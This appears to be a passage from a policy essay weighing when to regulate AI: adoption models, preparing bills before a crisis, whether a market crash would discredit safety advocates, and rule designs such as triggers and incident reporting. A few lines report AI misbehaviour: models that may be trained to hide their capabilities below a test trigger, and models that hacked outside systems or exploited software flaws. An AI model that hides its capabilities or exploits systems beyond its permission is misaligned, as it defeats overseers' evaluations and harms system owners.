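In this formula, p is the current probability of a disaster, Q is how many times better the new technology is than the old one, and r is the 4 percent discount rate, which sets how much less people value future output. The new technology improves by n a year and the old one by m, which is 2 percent. The 0.025 is the 5 percent yearly chance that a coming disaster arrives, multiplied by the 50 percent chance that a sector is then stuck. Damages are spread evenly between one and five times output. With these numbers, the following shares of the economy should be using the new technology.

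| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the economy should adopt the better technology more slowly, because a more capable technology also does more damage if people misuse it. And when future gains are very large, delaying them for a few years sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on damages being severe. In sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

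Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, so a government that waits to regulate lets this overly fast adoption continue. One remedy is to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous sectors and allow it elsewhere, which they compare to the EU's high-risk categories.

The model is a weaker argument for any particular AI law. Its numbers are guesses, and the starting chance of disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers. It covers the use of a technology across the economy, but some of the worst AI accidents might happen inside a developer's laboratory. It also assumes that people learn about the dangers at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If they learn mainly from using it, a few sectors should probably experiment early. According to the paper, faster adoption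 may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Economists usually worry about innovations spreading too slowly, so calls to pause AI reverse the normal concern (Gans 2024). In a separate paper, Gans found that in many of the scenarios he considered, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Courts have the advantage of knowing what went wrong, but liability only deters a company that expects to be able to pay. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and after a crash many developers might have few assets left.

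### Preparing for the next window

Drafting proposals in advance requires less foresight than acting at a peak in expectations or waiting for certainty. Supporters of this approach assume that an opportunity to legislate will come at some point, that it will be too brief to write a good law from scratch, and that politicians will then use the proposals already available.

People who favor preparing rules before a crisis like to cite the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed such an agency in 2007, when she was a law professor, and Congress created it three years later in response to the financial crisis. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), she says this was possible only because she and others had developed the idea and built some support for it before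 the crash. She considers most of the other reforms of the time modest and overcomplicated. Warren is describing her own success, and other proposals that were ready in 2008 failed, so her account shows that preparation can help but not how often it does.

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) wants Congress to prepare in the same way for a collapse in AI investment. He expects a rushed Congress to shelve any reform that takes time to design. His proposals include limits on deals in which chip and cloud companies invest in their own customers, prosecution of fraud, more generous unemployment insurance, and a law separating AI developers from the owners of data centers. He would also create a regulator for AI and digital markets.

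Ramzanali's list illustrates a weakness of preparation, since people prepare for the crisis they have in mind. His main proposals deal with finance, jobs and market power, so they would have been little help when Mythos appeared. Romano similarly complained that Congress adopts whatever financial laws are ready, even if they fit the problem badly. Advocates can reduce this risk by preparing several separate drafts and revising them every year. A new regulator might also be useful in more than one kind of crisis, if Congress gave it the power to test models.

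*Radical Optionality* goes further and recommends building governments' capacity to oversee AI before anyone knows which rules they will need. It argues that the stakes and the uncertainty justify this for optimists and pessimists alike. Skilled staff and testing laboratories can support many laws, whereas a finished bill may suit only one situation. But staff and laboratories need funding every year, and a legislature that has lost interest in AI can easily cut it.

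Others doubt that a lack of good proposals is the problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 online essay, argues that another hour spent persuading officials does more good than another hour of research. It reports that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society groups did. Warren's example supports persuasion as much as drafting, because she had to win supporters for her agency as well as design it.

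Leicht expects politicians to insist on their own priorities, such as protecting children or jobs, and to drop any advanced safety measure that gets in the way. He therefore advises safety advocates to find the best version of what politicians already want. For example, a child safety law could require companies to test whether their models deceive or flatter users, rather than only keeping children off chatbots. The same tests would be useful for more dangerous models.

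### Using a crash

Some campaigners see a crash as the best opportunity to restrict AI. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, predicts that AI companies would be short of money, their executives would be distracted, journalists would turn against the companies, and the public would be angry about the waste. His argument requires that a crash weakens the companies' political influence, that people who want restrictions can organize in time, and that they win lasting restrictions before the industry recovers. Banner's history of securities law somewhat supports the first condition, since crashes have often weakened opposition to regulation.

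Ellen prefers this to waiting for a "warning shot", an accident that alerts the world to the danger of AI. Nobody knows when such an accident would come or what form it would take. By the time an accident was serious enough to convince people, AI would already be powerful, and companies might still win support for building supposedly safer versions. Ellen also doesn't want to wait until many people might die.

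He concedes that a crash would make it harder to argue for rules against very powerful AI, because skepticism about the technology would peak. He wants a broader movement, and in the discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* he names artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists, some Christians and the families of deepfake victims as people who are already angry about AI. But the members of such a coalition want different things. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes traditional AI safety concerns as a very junior partner in the existing coalition. A campaign that succeeded after a crash might therefore limit data centers and protect artists' copyright without doing much about dangerous models.

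Ellen's readers also questioned whether a crash would weaken the companies enough. One expected the US government to support them, especially given competition with China. Another pointed out that the tech giants would survive and could buy failing developers. A crash would also leave a surplus of chips, so the remaining researchers could rent computing power cheaply for several years. Ellen accepted this last point and found it worrying, because researchers under less pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI. Ramzanali's proposal that the government turn stranded data centers into a public cloud would partly address this by leaving fewer cheap chips for private developers, though it would not reduce the total.

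Ellen also underestimated how well the companies would do. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a wager in which he would receive $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. Those odds implied that a crash had a 5 in 30 chance, or about 17 percent, and he thought the true chance was about 25 percent. For him to win, at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had to miss certain revenue targets. By early 2026 he could no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much. The bet was about revenue, so losing it doesn't rule out a collapse in investment, which he considered more likely. But a strategy that depends on a crash is no use while the boom continues, and this boom has outlasted several predictions of its end.

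### Whether a crash would discredit safety advocates

Leicht argues nearly the opposite of Ellen's case in *Bubble Politics*, an essay he wrote after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025. He thinks a crash could hurt advocates of safety rules more than AI developers, even if the technology keeps improving.

Leicht gives three reasons why a crash could happen without any failure of the technology. First, investors have bet on futures that can't all come true. For example, some are paying for a few countries to run AI for the whole world, while others are paying for every country to have its own data centers. When it becomes clear which side is wrong, its investments will lose their value. Second, AI companies rely on government support, such as help with energy and permits, and politicians may withdraw it if AI looks like a failure. Third, AI investment looks like a bubble, so nervous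 investors may sell at the first sign of trouble. Leicht expects the leading developers to survive a crash and keep making progress, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power.

The experts who take advanced AI most seriously have built their reputations on predicting faster progress than other people expected. If share prices collapsed, politicians might conclude that these experts had been wrong, whatever the models could do. Leicht expects four consequences:

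- The best-known experts would lose credibility, because officials keep notes and would compare old predictions with new ones.
- Policies that promote AI, such as subsidies and faster permits, would be harder to defend against environmental groups, unions and copyright holders.
- Rules against catastrophic risks would lose support, because the case for them usually depends on believing in rapid progress.
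- Politicians would find it easier to campaign against AI in general and to dismiss careful claims about what it can do.

He thinks it is too late for these experts to hedge, because skeptics will treat any new qualifications as further evidence of a bubble. If they insist after a crash that they were right about the technology and never promised anything about share prices, they will only remind people of their old claims. He advises them to "do nothing", meaning that they should deliberately stay quiet until the conversation resumes. In his view, a small crash might even help by separating the debate about advanced AI from the success of particular products. He also thinks it quite plausible that investors would just move their money to other AI companies.

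Leicht reports that officials asked him in 2025 whether the reaction to GPT-5 meant that AI was failing, so at least some of them judge the technology by its products. But lawmakers kept acting. Newsom signed SB 53 the month after the stock market dipped over GPT-5, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a month after the Nasdaq's low in November 2025.

Falling share prices in late 2026 have not discredited safety advocates either. The White House set deadlines for outside auditors on December 3, two weeks after the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year. By then, officials had seen Mythos find and exploit flaws in software and OpenAI's models hack outside systems, so they no longer had to trust anyone's predictions. Expert forecasts had also mostly been too low.

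This is still a weak test of Leicht's argument, because total AI spending has not fallen and few people think AI has failed. A long collapse in investment during a year without impressive new models would be a much better test. Such a year could do more damage now than in 2025, because more politicians have staked their reputations on AI being important.

The growth of hostility to AI fits Leicht's account less well. He expected a crash to make populism against AI much more attractive, but fear of AI's success has so far been enough to produce it during the boom. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* describes data center protests across the country and much more political interest in AI than six months earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national halt to data center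 construction until strong rules were in place.

Leicht and Ellen agree that a crash would make catastrophic risks harder to talk about, but they disagree about whether the remaining anger would be useful. Advocates who can argue for a rule without predicting rapid progress, for instance by pointing to incidents that have already happened, would be safer either way.

### A worked example

An invented example can show what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Let a well-informed rule that is in force when society needs it be worth 1. A rule passed now survives until then with probability s, but because lawmakers know less today, it is worth only a fraction q of the better one. A later window opens in time with probability w. If advocates can make only one attempt, the two strategies are worth

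acting now: s × q
waiting: w × 1 = w.

With s = 0.7 and q = 0.6, acting now is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Advocates should therefore act now if they think the chance of a later window is below 42 percent, and wait if they think it is higher.

The answer changes if they can try again. Suppose lawmakers can replace the early rule with the better one whenever the later window opens, and that this is independent of whether the early rule has survived. Acting now is then worth 1 if the window opens and 0.42 on average if it doesn't:

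w + (1 − w) × 0.42.

With w = 0.5, this comes to 0.71, compared with 0.5 for waiting. Acting now gives a higher value than waiting for any w below 1, because the early rule still provides protection if the window never opens.

An early rule may also do harm, for example by delaying useful products or driving small companies out of business. The table shows the effect of a harm of 0.1 on the same scale.

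| Can lawmakers replace the early rule later? | Cost of the early rule | Value of acting now | Acting now is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.42 | w is below 0.42 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.32 | w is below 0.32 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.42 + 0.58w | w is below 1 |
| Yes | 0.1 | 0.32 + 0.58w | w is below 0.76 |

The last two rows assume that passing a rule now does not affect the chance of a later window, but it might lower that chance if politicians decide they have dealt with AI. Suppose the chance is 60 percent if nobody acts now. If acting now does no direct harm, it is still better than waiting as long as the chance of a later window stays above about 31 percent, roughly half its original level, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.31 ≈ 0.60.

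People who disagree about timing often disagree about w, which depends on how soon they expect the danger. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within two years can count on far fewer windows than someone who expects 20 years of gradual change. They may also disagree about s, which should be lower for an executive order than for a statute. Preparation raises both q and w, because a good draft improves a rule passed today and makes it easier to use the next window. If preparation raised q from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, acting now with a single attempt would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

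### Rules for a slump and for a surprise

How easily lawmakers can replace or adjust a rule depends partly on how they write it. To stay useful after a surprise, a law needs a process for changing it, but opponents can use the same process to weaken it in a downturn.

| Design | Real provision | In a downturn | After a capability surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | US security rules for chemical plants | Opponents only have to block renewal | The renewal date forces a new debate, but it may be years away |
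| Scheduled review | California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53 | Companies get a regular chance to ask for relief | Legislators get advice but still have to pass an amendment |
| Delegated updating | The Commission's power to move the AI Act's compute threshold | Officials can loosen the rule without a new law | Officials can respond in months, if they choose to |
| Trigger-based rule | The AI Act's extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Companies below the trigger have little reason to fight it | Duties start automatically, if the trigger measures the right thing |
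| Duties that cost little while capability is low | SB 53's reports of serious incidents | Companies save little by getting rid of it | Officials learn about the danger but may lack the power to stop it |

The chemical plant rules show that a sunset clause can end a safety program despite broad support in Congress. From 2007, the federal government required high-risk plants to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew the program, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program expired a few days later.

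Lawmakers can also make a rule stricter over time by putting an end date on a concession. Colorado's new AI law gives violators a 60-day grace period, but unless the legislature acts, that concession ends in 2030 and the law's duties remain.

Scheduled reviews are safer than sunset clauses because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recommends that officials continually gather evidence, adjust rules, and improve how they learn. However, for years California's regulator mostly used reviews of its electric car mandate to loosen it. A review helps most if it includes evidence that did not come from the regulated companies.

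Letting an agency update a rule is the fastest way to correct it, whether by tightening or loosening it, as NIH's frequent revisions of the DNA guidelines showed, but officials may leave the power unused. Legislators can also allow changes in only one direction. A federal law lets the Energy Department tighten efficiency standards for appliances but not weaken them, and requires it to review them at least every six years. On paper, this protects the standards from a hostile administration, but in 2025 the department proposed weakening or withdrawing many of them. A similar limit on the DNA guidelines would have kept the original precautions in place even after experiments showed that many were unnecessary.

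Leicht is skeptical that trigger-based rules can settle the argument between acting and waiting. A legislature can pass such a rule now, and it affects companies only when the danger becomes real, but the trigger is hard to design. A vague one, such as the judgment of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure of their duties. If the trigger is a precise test score, developers may train their models to stay below it or to hide what they can do. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. The EU's experience with its high-risk rules supports part of this argument, since the Council and Parliament rejected the Commission's conditional start and chose fixed dates.

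The AI Act avoids some of these problems by letting the Commission use its judgment to add capable models that fall below the compute threshold. But this works only if the Commission has enough skilled staff to notice such a model and is willing to act against the company that made it, which may be European.

Reporting duties are less burdensome. Under SB 53, large developers must report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer whose models cause no such incidents has little to do beyond watching for them, so nobody gains much by repealing the duty if AI disappoints. The number of reports will increase without a new law if AI becomes much more dangerous.

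Leicht supports such duties but thinks they make poor politics on their own. Politicians find it awkward to call AI the greatest risk in history and then propose only that companies file reports. They may also be unable to do much when an alarming report arrives. A legislature could address both problems by linking reports to stronger powers, such as letting a regulator pause a model's release for 30 days after a serious incident. The trigger would then be a past event, which is harder for a developer to manipulate than a test score, though the developer could still try to conceal it.
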